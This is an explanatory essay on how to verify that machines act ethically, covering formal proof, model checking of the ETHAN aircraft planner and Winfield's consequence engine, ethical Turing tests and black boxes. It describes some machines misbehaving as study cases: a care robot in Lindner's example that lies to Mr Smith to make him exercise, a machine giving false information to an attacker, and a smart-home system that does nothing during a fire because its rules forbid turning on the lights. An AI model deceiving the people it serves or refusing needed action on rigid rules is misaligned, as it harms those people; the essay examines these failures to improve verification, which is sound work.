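# How to verify that a machine is ethical: proof, justification, ethical Turing tests and ethical black boxes

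## What does it mean to verify that a machine is ethical?

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how machines should behave towards people and how to build machines that behave that way. In one early working example, researchers programmed Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics, to remind a patient to take medicine and to email an overseer, typically a doctor, if the patient refused. The researchers, who described the robot in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, believed it was the first to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

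The robot balances three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm that a missed dose may cause, and to respect the choice of a competent adult. The doctor supplies the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the dose could do, and how long before that good would be lost. As the hours pass, the robot recalculates how far it is meeting or breaching each duty. It reminds the patient once its principle ranks reminding above waiting, and it emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

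Watching a robot is not enough to establish whether it behaved ethically. Suppose a patient refuses a tablet at eleven in the morning and the robot reports her by email at three. The email would look the same whether the robot had weighed her autonomy against her health or a programmer had set a four-hour timer.

### Verification and validation

Things could have gone wrong in three ways. First, the rules may be bad. The robot's principle lets it challenge a patient whenever accepting her refusal would fail to prevent harm, and some people will think a competent adult's refusal should count for more. Second, the rules may be good, but a coding error may stop the robot from following them. Third, the robot may follow good rules in every case its designers considered, but then meet a patient who refuses because the last tablet made her vomit, a fact that none of the robot's numbers represents.

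*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) lists three steps towards confidence in a system: specify precisely what it must do in a given circumstance, verify that it does so, and validate that these requirements are what its users want. The paper also uses "validation" more loosely, to mean confirming that the finished system behaves as intended in use, but the narrower sense makes it easier to see which failure a piece of evidence rules out.

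Validation is the closest engineering comes to checking whether the rules are right, but the two are not quite the same. For example, the website Robohub put a case much like Nao's to the public: Annie, an elderly woman living at home, refuses her prescribed medication, and her robot's primary duty is to guarantee her safety and well-being. Robohub argued that potential users should have a say in how such robots behave, along with academics, engineers and lawmakers. Their answers would show what people want, but not whether they are right to want it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, points out that much of the world once broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable.

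Experts disagree too. Nao's makers would not let machines decide on their own where ethicists have no agreed answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that declining to act is itself a moral choice. The reminder robot supports their point, because if it doesn't report a patient's refusal, she goes without her medicine.

Verification may not cover unforeseen cases, because it is limited to the specification and the description of the surroundings that engineers used when they checked the robot. Nao's makers thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to anticipate every decision a robot might face, so they gave it a general principle to apply to new situations. This should help when a new situation differs in degree, as with a more dangerous illness or a longer delay, but not when it contains something morally important that the robot cannot detect.

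This weakness is common in the field. Dennis and Slavkovik observe in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018) that researchers in machine ethics generally assume, usually without saying so, that something else will supply the ethical component with detailed and sometimes highly nuanced information. Tests of language models have a similar gap. According to *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on evaluating the ethics of these models and found that the vast majority used prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A model can do well on such scenarios without having to detect a moral problem on its own.

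### Kinds of ethical machine

How much evidence we need to verify that a machine is ethical depends on how much of the moral reasoning the machine does itself. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor restated a classification he first published in 2006. Researchers still use it; Czyszczoń (2025), for example, tests it against the European Union's AI Act.

- **Ethical impact agents** have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
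- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount is one.
- **Explicit ethical agents** represent right and wrong in some form and use that representation when they decide. Nao, with its duties and its principle, is a modest case.
- **Full ethical agents** also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

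Explicit agents are the main concern of machine ethics, and they need a different kind of assurance from implicit ones. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, illustrate the difference with a robotic floor cleaner. If the manufacturer can guarantee that the cleaner will never push a toddler down the stairs, it is implicitly ethical, and a push would be a defect, like a toaster electrocuting its owner. In an open environment, nobody can give that guarantee. The manufacturer can at most offer assurance that the machine will always take certain considerations into account, along with a theory, open to revision, of how it tends to choose.

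The same authors object to Moor's distinction, which requires looking at the machine's internal logic. They would instead classify a machine by what an observer can predict about its behavior. On their definition, a machine is explicit only if nobody can guarantee that it will always act ethically, so if someone has proved in advance that it will, it is not explicit. They therefore class as implicit the ethical governor designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a component that assesses a machine's possible actions and blocks the forbidden ones. Dennis and Slavkovik call the same governor explicit. Most of the literature follows this broader usage, under which a machine can be explicit even if someone has proved that it will always act ethically.

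Both camps agree that evidence is hardest to get for the machines that most need it. Dennis and Slavkovik recommend implicit agents wherever they are adequate, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine. They reserve explicit agents for settings too complex or unpredictable for engineers to do this.

A second classification concerns where the ethics comes from. In a top-down design, people choose the ethical rules or theory and program the machine to apply them. Dennis and Slavkovik describe ETHAN, a top-down system for emergencies. Its planning software proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical concerns that the plan would violate. ETHAN then uses an ethical policy, which ranks principles by how serious it is to violate them, to pick the plan with the least serious violations. If two plans tie, it picks the one with fewer violations.

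In a bottom-up design, the machine learns ethical behaviour from examples, rewards or other data. Charisi and colleagues cite a 2016 program by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman that learned which of two actions was more moral from rewards for correct choices and penalties for wrong ones. Language models are largely bottom-up, because they acquire most of whatever ethics they have in training.

Hybrid designs combine the two, for example by learning rules and then storing them in logical form. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this. An ethicist describes a dilemma, says which of two actions is better, and scores how far each action satisfies or violates the relevant duties. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead. Taking control of the car scores two points higher than leaving the driver alone on staying in lane, but two points lower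 on respect for the driver's autonomy. The ethicist judges that the car should take control. The program used six such cases to derive a readable rule, under which an action is preferable if it meets any one of five conditions. Nao's principle came from a similar process, which its makers carried out while designing the software before writing the result into the robot.

Researchers do not always apply these labels the same way. Charisi and colleagues classified GenEth as machine learning and knew of no implemented hybrid. Three years later, Tolmeijer and colleagues classified GenEth as a hybrid and put a little less than a quarter of their 48 machines in that class. Most of the rest were top-down.

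A top-down design helps verification because it provides something to check the machine against. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, asks what a bottom-up machine's decisions should be compared with, since two agents may read a situation differently and make different choices, neither of them plainly immoral. It is also hard to prove anything about learned systems, because their rules, if they have any, are not written down. However, a top-down designer must choose a moral theory before the machine is put to use and must largely foresee the problems it will meet. Charisi and colleagues doubt that learning avoids the choice of theory, because somebody still has to configure the system to attend to some features of the data and ignore others, and configuring it to consider consequences but not motives already favours one kind of moral theory.

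### Who needs the evidence

Charisi and colleagues base the choice of method on who will use the result. Designers need to find faults while they can still fix them, so they want evidence that shows where in the system a fault lies. For Nao's programmers, a list of cases in which the robot sends its email too early would be more useful than a certificate.

Users need to know what the machine will do to them, in terms they can understand. The patient wants to know whether the robot will report her and how soon. For care robots, the paper suggests a "Why did you do that?" button and a way to ask what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation. Users also differ from one another. In a poll the paper cites on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, the answer depended on who owned the robot. The paper also warns that a robot may appear experienced, benevolent or sympathetic,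 and that this appearance is not evidence of the rules it follows.

A regulator decides before the machine goes on sale, and for every patient at once, so good behaviour in a demonstration is weak evidence. The regulator must be able to compare the robot's ethics with a standard, so Charisi and colleagues propose that manufacturers store those ethics in the machine in a common, readable format. Accident investigators examine a single event after it has happened. If the patient fell ill at noon and the robot sent no email, they need to know what figure for harm the robot was using then and what it calculated from that figure. A proof that the robot generally follows its principle would not show this. Lawyers and expert witnesses need the same records and an explanation of how the robot reasons, which manufacturers may regard as a trade secret.

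### Four kinds of evidence

**Proof.** Formal verification uses mathematical proof or an exhaustive check of a formal description of the system. In model checking, its most popular form, a program examines every possible run of the system or of a model of it. The result covers every case within its assumptions, one of which, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, is that the specification is correct.

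**Justification.** A justification gives the reasons offered to show that a decision was right, as distinct from the causes that produced it. With GenEth's rules, a machine can cite the condition that decided a case and the ethicists' examples behind that condition. Moor thought asking a robot for its justifications would probably be the most credible way to judge its competence, because people disagree too often for their verdicts to be the standard.

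An ethical Turing test, modelled on Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence, compares a machine's moral judgements or conduct with those of people. In Anderson and Anderson's version, the machine and an ethicist are given the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's.

**Inspection of internal states.** An ethical black box records a robot's sensor data, actions and internal decision states for later investigation. In a learned model the internal states are unlabelled, so investigators must first work out what they represent and do, which is the aim of interpretability research.

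Few builders of ethical machines used any of these methods with much rigour. Over half of the work that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios. About half of the rest used tests, and the other half used formal proof.

Work in machine ethics brought the methods together, notably the paper by Charisi and colleagues, whose nine authors included philosophers and engineers. The paper grew out of a week of discussions in May 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Engineering Moral Machines*, the report on that seminar by Fisher, List and colleagues, described the possibility of formal verification as a clear advantage of rule-based designs. It was vaguer about trained systems, whose moral behaviour "should be somehow tested". The seminar's discussion group on implementation agreed that some machines,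 including driverless cars, should carry ethical black boxes.

Charisi and colleagues roughly divided this work among different methods. Where a machine follows mathematically specified rules, engineers can try to prove things about its high-level decisions. They are unlikely to manage this for a complete, complex system, so the paper recommends that they state clearly how much they have checked and let the regulator, manufacturer or user decide whether that is enough. The paper describes ethical Turing tests as the existing way to validate systems that learn, but cautions that all the old objections to Turing's own test can be raised again. Because these systems have no written specification, the test has to check both whether the machine learned what it was taught and whether what it was taught was right. A mismatch with the ethicist may indicate a failure of either. The ethical black box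 is used in accident investigation, where it can show, only after the fact, why a robot made a wrong decision.

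## How can a proof show that a machine follows its ethical rules?

A proof can cover cases that nobody thought of, whereas tests show only what a robot did in the cases tried. Such proofs usually come from model checking. The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, with colleagues, have done much of the work on applying it to ethical machines.

### Searching every possible run

Model checking starts from a description of the states a system can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* gives a small example, a controller with two rules: it stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is one. Its sensors tell it only whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path, so it can receive four inputs: an obstacle, a path, both or neither.

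Next, the engineer writes down a property that the system ought to have. In this case, whenever the controller believes there is an obstacle, it should try to stop. Engineers usually write such properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

□(B obstacle → stop)

The box means "always", B means "the agent believes" and the arrow means "if … then".

The model checker then tries all four inputs from the starting state, and all four again from each state that results. The number of possible input sequences soon becomes enormous, but the number of distinct states is fixed, and the checker needs to explore each state only once. When it runs out of new states, it has covered every possible run, however long. If a run breaks the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. In this example, both rules apply when the input includes both an obstacle and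 a path, and a controller that followed the path in that case would fail the check.

Counterexamples can be as useful as proofs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, describe a satellite that a leaking fuel line can knock off its path. They tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, it would always get back. The proof failed and exposed several bugs. In one, an instruction to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was still recovering, and it tried to go to two places at once. To find this bug by testing, a tester would have had to think of sending that instruction during the recovery.

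Engineers often check a simplified model of a program, which leaves open whether the program matches the model. Dennis and Fisher's group checks the program itself. Java PathFinder, an open-source tool, explores all possible executions of a Java program, and the group extended it into AJPF, which handles decision-making programs written in special languages such as Gwendolen. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends Gwendolen and AJPF, partly because AJPF checks the code the robot will actually run and does so in advance, so the check does not slow the robot down.

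A proof can also be made without a search. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties* starts from an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules, derives logical properties from it, and then uses a proof framework to show that an agent's behaviour has those properties.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

Nobody can search every state of a whole robot, because its speed, position and motor currents vary continuously and so it has infinitely many states. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore separate the part that makes the important choices from the rest. In an unmanned aircraft, an autopilot handles the continuous control needed to fly to a destination. Engineers can analyse the autopilot mathematically and test it in simulation, and they test the sensors and engines in the real world. A higher-level program, called the agent, chooses the destination and steps in when something goes wrong.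 The agent rarely deals with exact sensor readings. For example, it may need to know only whether the fuel has dropped below a threshold. Using yes-or-no facts like this keeps the number of states small enough to search.

Gwendolen agents follow the "beliefs, desires and intentions" approach. Beliefs are the program's stored information, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans for acting on a goal when the agent holds certain beliefs. In an example plan from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes that it has money but no food, sets itself the goal of going to the shop, buys food, sets itself the goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. These mental terms are names for data structures and do not imply that the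 program has a mind.

Because the beliefs are explicit, the checker can prove things about the reasons for a choice as well as the choice. Take a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. The group proved that whenever it believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The engineers let the checker branch at each sensor report, following one run in which the robot detects a survivor and another in which it does not. The proof therefore holds whatever the sensors report, but it does not guarantee that the area is empty when the robot leaves. If the sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, the robot leaves and the survivor may die, yet the property is still true. To prove that the robot either finds the person or leaves an area that really is empty, the engineers must also assume that its sensors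 work.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for settling for proofs about an agent's choices. First, nobody has a perfect model of the world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will lead to. Second, we judge people in much the same way. We regard someone as acting safely if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. Fisher and colleagues also point out that regulators certifying a piloted aircraft generally assume that the pilot means well, whereas an agent's intentions can be inspected.

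The comparison with people is reasonable, but we also expect people to watch for danger. A robot that could not detect danger would pass the check, because it would never believe that an option was dangerous. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that someone must separately analyse how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are. Their proofs can show that a machine never knowingly chooses a dangerous option, which they consider the most crucial thing to establish.

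### An aircraft with no brakes

So far, the properties have been rules that the agent can always keep. Ethics is harder when every option breaks a rule. According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), Ronald Arkin's ethical governor suppresses, restricts or transforms a system's lethal output to keep it within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. But prohibition alone does not settle what the machine should do if every available action is forbidden.

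In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues moved the governor inside the agent, where it ranks plans instead of vetoing them. They extended Gwendolen to build ETHAN, the emergency planner introduced earlier. ETHAN may violate an ethical concern only when no available plan is more ethical. In normal operation it uses ordinary plans, which the designers assume to be ethical and have checked against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. It uses ethical reasoning only if it has no plan for the situation or its plans have failed, and it then gets new, labelled plans from a separate planner.

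The group developed its test scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail, and a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The ethical policy ranks four concerns from least to most serious: damaging the unmanned aircraft (1), hitting airport hardware (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4). The planner returns three routes.

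| Route | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), person (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

ETHAN compares plans two at a time. Plan A is more ethical than plan B if B violates some concern that is worse than everything A violates. If the worst concerns they violate are equally serious, the agent compares the plans rank by rank, from most to least serious, and the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where they differ is more ethical. If the plans have the same number of violations at every rank, they are equally ethical.

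The agent turns left because hitting a person (3), the danger on the right, is worse than either of the risks on the left (1 and 2), and hitting a manned aircraft (4), the danger straight ahead, is worse still. If it had simply counted violations, it would have flown into the manned aircraft, because going straight on violates one concern and each turn violates two.

The tie-break matters in another of the group's scenarios, in which the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. Landing in a field with people in it risks a violation of rank 5, so the agent rejects that option. Landing on an empty public road and landing in a field under power lines both risk damaging critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. Only the power-line field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which has rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

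Two errors in the published paper could confuse anyone who tries to reproduce these results. As printed, the first condition compares the concerns that plan B violates with each other and leaves out plan A's. No plan could satisfy it, because no concern is worse than itself. Dennis later restated the ordering in words as a comparison between the worst concerns of two different plans, which is clearly the intended meaning. The program listing for the brake failure also numbers the ranks backwards, with 4 for damage to the aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. If we put those numbers into the ordering as the text defines it, the aircraft's first choice is to go straight on, its second is to turn right, and its last is to turn left. The listing for another scenario in the same paper uses the text's numbering.

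Though harmless in print, a slip like this would be dangerous in a real aircraft, and a proof might not catch it. If the engineers took the ranking for both the program and the property from the same faulty file, both would be backwards, and the model checker would report that the aircraft obeyed its policy.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) use a similar ordering that is easier to follow. They count how many properties each action violates at each priority level, starting from the highest, and prefer the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. In the brake failure, going straight has one violation at level 4 and the other routes have none, so going straight is ruled out. At level 3, turning right has one violation and turning left has none, so the machine turns left. In Drechsler and Plump's own example, an attacker asks where somebody is.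 Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so the machine gives false information, although no rule states that lying is permissible to save a life. The priorities only rank the properties, so these numbers don't mean that life is twice as important as truth. If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that its ethical rules do not settle the choice, and a person can then intervene.

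Orderings of this kind are simple to check partly because they leave a lot out. ETHAN considers only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how serious or likely the violation is, so a slight chance of clipping the manned aircraft counts the same as a near-certain crash. ETHAN also accepts the planner's labels without checking them. In the brake-failure scenario, there are runway lights on both sides, but the planner's label for turning right omits the lights on that side. This omission does not change the result, but if the label had also omitted the person, the aircraft would have turned right and the agent would still have followed its policy.

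### What the group proved

The proofs in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* concern a mid-air encounter. The unmanned aircraft is cruising when another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, which the agent tries, but the intruder is still coming towards it. The planner then offers three plans:

- turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2);
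- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4);
- make an emergency landing, which breaks a rule about low flying (rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and an aircraft (rank 4).

The agent turns left first. If that fails too, it returns to base.

To check these choices, Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan either succeed or fail. They then proved one property for each of the four concerns. Each has the form:

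□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

Here φ is a concern, and L is a list of concerns at least as serious. The property means that whenever the agent picks a plan that violates φ, every plan it has not yet tried violates something in L. For instance, the agent accepts a risk of hitting another aircraft only if all the remaining plans carry that risk too. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

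These four properties don't quite guarantee that the agent takes the most ethical option. After the left turn fails, they would allow it to choose the emergency landing over the return to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, so each is an acceptable excuse for choosing the other, even though the landing also endangers whatever is on the ground. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the later journal article, reports the stronger result that the agent chooses "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

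According to Dennis, the group searched the aircraft's options in three ways. In the first, the same plans could succeed or fail. In the second, the plans had no content, and the checker gave them every possible combination of violated concerns and confirmed that the agent always chose the least unethical plan. In the third, the plans and their consequences stayed fixed while the checker varied which plans were available. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes this third version for an emergency landing with four possible sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field under power lines and a field with people in it. In all fifteen combinations with at least one site available, the aircraft landed on the road only if it could not use the empty field.

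The result for plans without content is the most general, because it does not depend on what any particular plan involves. A pilot or regulator can understand the result for landing sites and object to it. Neither result guarantees a good outcome, because the most ethical plan available can still be terrible. If the planner offered only the field with people in it, the verified aircraft would land there. The proof also did not cover the planner, whose answers the group wrote by hand for these scenarios.

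### A robot that keeps people out of a hole

ETHAN receives its plans with their ethical risks already labelled. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built a robot that works out the risks itself, using a system he calls a consequence engine. The engine runs alongside the robot's normal controller and contains a simulator. As Winfield (2025) describes it, the simulator has a model of the world, models of the robot and of others nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. It tests each possible next action in turn, typically about 30 every half second, and estimates what would happen. A layer of safety and ethical logic then uses these predictions to change which action the robot takes.

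The ethical rule has the robot take one of its default safe actions if the human would be equally safe whatever it did. Otherwise, the robot takes the action that is least unsafe for the human. The designers suggested scoring each predicted outcome as 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot may therefore bump into someone, which it would normally avoid, to stop them from falling.

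Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small, fairly simple mobile robots. One, the ethical robot, had the consequence engine. Others stood in for humans and headed straight for a hole, which was a marked area that only the ethical robot had information about. The "humans" were programmed to avoid collisions, so the ethical robot could turn one away by getting in front of it. With one "human", it succeeded every time.

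The researchers then added a second "human", timed so that the robot would notice both at about the same moment. Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the trials. The robot saved one "human" in 16 runs and both in 3, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to reach one of them. Videos showed that it failed because it started towards one "human", noticed the other, changed direction and arrived too late for either. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

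In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) asked what they could prove about such a robot. A model checker needs a finite number of states, which a physical arena does not provide, so they rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the middle, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square if the straight line to it is clear, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The consequence engine first narrows the robot's moves to the ethically best ones, and a separate part of the program then picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

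The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but in some runs a human fell in the hole. The researchers did prove that if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, that human does not fall. They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that the first human never fell and the second fell with probability 0.71875.

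The cause was the robot's opening move. Until a human has taken a step, the robot cannot detect that anyone is in danger, so the consequence engine rates all the safe moves equally. The other part of the program then chooses the one nearest the goal, which is always the far corner. The hole now lies between the robot and the second human, so when that human reaches the edge, the robot cannot get there in a straight line without falling in.

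On the grid, at least one human was always safe, and both were safe in about 28% of cases. The physical e-puck robots did worse on both measures. The grid figures are not an estimate of how those robots would perform, because the simulated robot could cross the whole grid in one step and the simulated humans moved at random instead of steadily towards the hole.

### Checking the decisions alone

The second human usually fell, but the researchers wanted to know whether the consequence engine was choosing correctly. They removed the grid, the robot and the humans and gave the engine four abstract actions to choose from. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, a human has a collision, and the robot has a collision. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four together, and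 the model checker went through every combination.

In one case, the first action leads to a collision for the robot, the second to a collision for a human, the third to a human in the hole and the fourth to the robot in the hole. A collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10. The engine first compares the scores for humans, which are 0, 4, 10 and 0, and keeps the first and fourth actions because they score lowest. It then compares those two actions' scores for the robot, which are 4 and 10, and selects the first action.

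From the full search, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if every alternative would put a human in the hole, put the robot in the hole or cause a human to collide with something. The engine therefore ranks human safety above the robot's, as its designers intended. Dennis and Fisher report a similar check on a later governor that ranked tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The check covered every way two or three tasks could compare under each law, and showed that the governor broke the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second.

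The engine chose correctly in all 65,536 combinations, yet a human still fell in the hole 72% of the time. These results are consistent because the proof concerns how the engine ranks the predictions it receives, and the second human fell because of things that happen before and after that ranking. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless move to the corner would leave the robot unable to help later. The robot preferred the corner because of a navigation setting in the part of the program that heads for the goal. This setting had no ethical content, but it strongly affected whether the second human survived. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield note that the result would have been different if that part of the program had chosen at random among equally distant safe squares.

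The proof is still useful to an engineer trying to fix the robot. It rules out that the engine put the robot's own safety or its goal above a human life, so the engineer can focus on the robot's route and its foresight. Without evidence about the rest of the system, the proof is much less useful to someone deciding whether to let the robot near people.

Physical trials provide some of that evidence. In those trials, the e-pucks lost time when they changed direction, and people fell as a result. The grid simulation could not expose this problem because its robot can reach any clear square in one step, so it loses little by changing direction. The proof about the engine would not have ruled the problem out either. When two people are heading for the hole and the robot can reach only one, both rescues score the same because each leaves the other person to fall. An engine could therefore satisfy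 every theorem and still switch between the two until it was too late to save anyone.

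## Does such a proof show that the rules are right?

The proofs about ETHAN and the consequence engine take the ranking of harms as given. Somebody still has to decide whether the ranking is right, and the obvious people to ask are those the machine will affect.

### Approval by the people affected

There is a good case for relying on people's approval of the rules. People disagree about many moral questions, so engineers often have no agreed answer to compare a machine with. But the people who will live with the machine can decide which values matter in their setting and how to rank them. A top-down design has explicit rules, so patients, lawyers and regulators can read them before anyone switches the machine on and reject any they dislike. The machine then runs the rules they approved. One could argue, as Dennis and Fisher put it, that such a machine is "correct by construction" and needs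 no further verification.

The case is stronger if the rules are easy to read. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule language close to ordinary English. One rule, for a robot that helps patients dress, is "when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen". A nurse with no training in logic could read this and object that ten minutes is too long for a cold patient to wait.

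All this assumes that people can tell from a set of rules what a machine following them will do. Dennis and Fisher doubt this because of a mistake they and their colleagues made.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

The mistake involved the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad effects. It permits some harm as a side effect of doing good, but never as the means. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned the principle into five logical conditions that a program can check. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), then rebuilt that software as Juno, a system that can be model checked, and used it to run a simulated smart home.

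Dennis and Fisher give a simplified model of the home. It is dark and there is a fire. The system can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Five causal rules connect these actions to their results:

- The lights are on if the system turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the system attempts an evacuation and they can see.
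- There is danger in the house if there is a fire.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger.

The model assigns a utility of −1 to the lights being on, because they use resources, and +10 to people being safe. It also records what each action is for. The system turns on the lights so that the lights will be on, and attempts an evacuation so that people will leave.

Anyone would expect the system to turn on the lights and evacuate. The table shows whether that choice meets the five conditions, assuming that any utility the model does not list is zero.

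| Condition | Lights and evacuation, at night | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself has a utility of at least 0 | Neither action has a listed utility | Passes |
| 2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0 | The system intends the lights to be on (−1) | Fails |
| 3. Some intended consequence has a utility above 0 | Lights on is −1, and people leaving has no listed utility | Fails |
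| 4. No negative consequence is the means to a positive one | Lights on (−1) leads to people being safe (+10) | Fails |
| 5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0 | −1 + 10 = 9 | Passes |

Dennis and Fisher discuss only condition 4. To decide whether one thing caused another, the program removes the first from the model and checks whether the second still happens. Without the lights, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. The lights therefore count as a cause of their safety. Because the lights have a negative utility, they also count as a harmful means. Even a utility of −0.001 would rule out the evacuation, since the size of the harm makes no difference.

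The other two options fail condition 5. If the system attempts an evacuation in the dark, nobody can see to leave, and the total is 0. If it only turns on the lights, the total is −1. Juno does nothing when no action is permissible, so the residents would stay in a dark, burning house to avoid the −1 for turning on the lights.

Conditions 2 and 3 also fail on the printed values. Condition 2 fails because the model lists the lights among the intended consequences. Condition 3 depends on the value of people leaving the house, which the model does not give. Dennis sets it at −1 in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of slides on the same example. Leaving would then be a harmful means to safety, and the house would not evacuate even in daylight. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues gave leaving a small negative value that rises to zero in a fire, but zero is not enough for condition 3. If the model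 listed people's safety as the intended result of both actions, conditions 2 and 3 would be met and only condition 4 would fail, as in Dennis and Fisher's account. The full model may have worked this way. Still, the published version is half a page long, was written by specialists, and has faults that their discussion does not mention, which rather supports their doubts about approval by lay readers.

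### Repairing the model

The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to the electricity used rather than to the lights. Electricity use results from the lights being on, but it causes nothing in the model. If the program removes the electricity use and leaves the lights on, people can still see and escape. The electricity use then counts as a side effect, and condition 4 is met.

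This seems reasonable for a lighting bill, but the same change could also justify much worse actions. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie (−1), exercises and becomes healthier (+5). Condition 4 forbids the lie because a bad effect, his false belief, is the means to his health. But a modeller could give the false belief a utility of zero and assign the −1 to a further result, such as an insult to his dignity. The lie would then be permissible. Both models have the same structure, so logic alone cannot show that the change is legitimate for the lights but not for the lie.

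The formal definition of a cause can also lead to verdicts that people don't expect. In another of Lindner and colleagues' cases, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard. The program permits this under a ban on harmful means, because the victim would have drowned anyway and so, by the program's test, being thrown overboard did not cause the death. Many people would expect the ban to forbid it, so someone who approved the principle in words might not approve of how the program applies it.

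The wording itself varies. Lindner and colleagues forbid a harmful means only to a positive result. As Dennis and Fisher print condition 4, everything that a negative consequence causes must be negative too:

(x ⇝ y and u(x) < 0) → u(y) < 0

Here x ⇝ y means that x caused y, and u is utility. This version also forbids using a harmful means to reach a neutral result, such as turning on the lights so that people can see, if seeing has a utility of zero. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives another formal treatment. A proof that a machine obeys the principle of double effect therefore applies to only one version of the principle.

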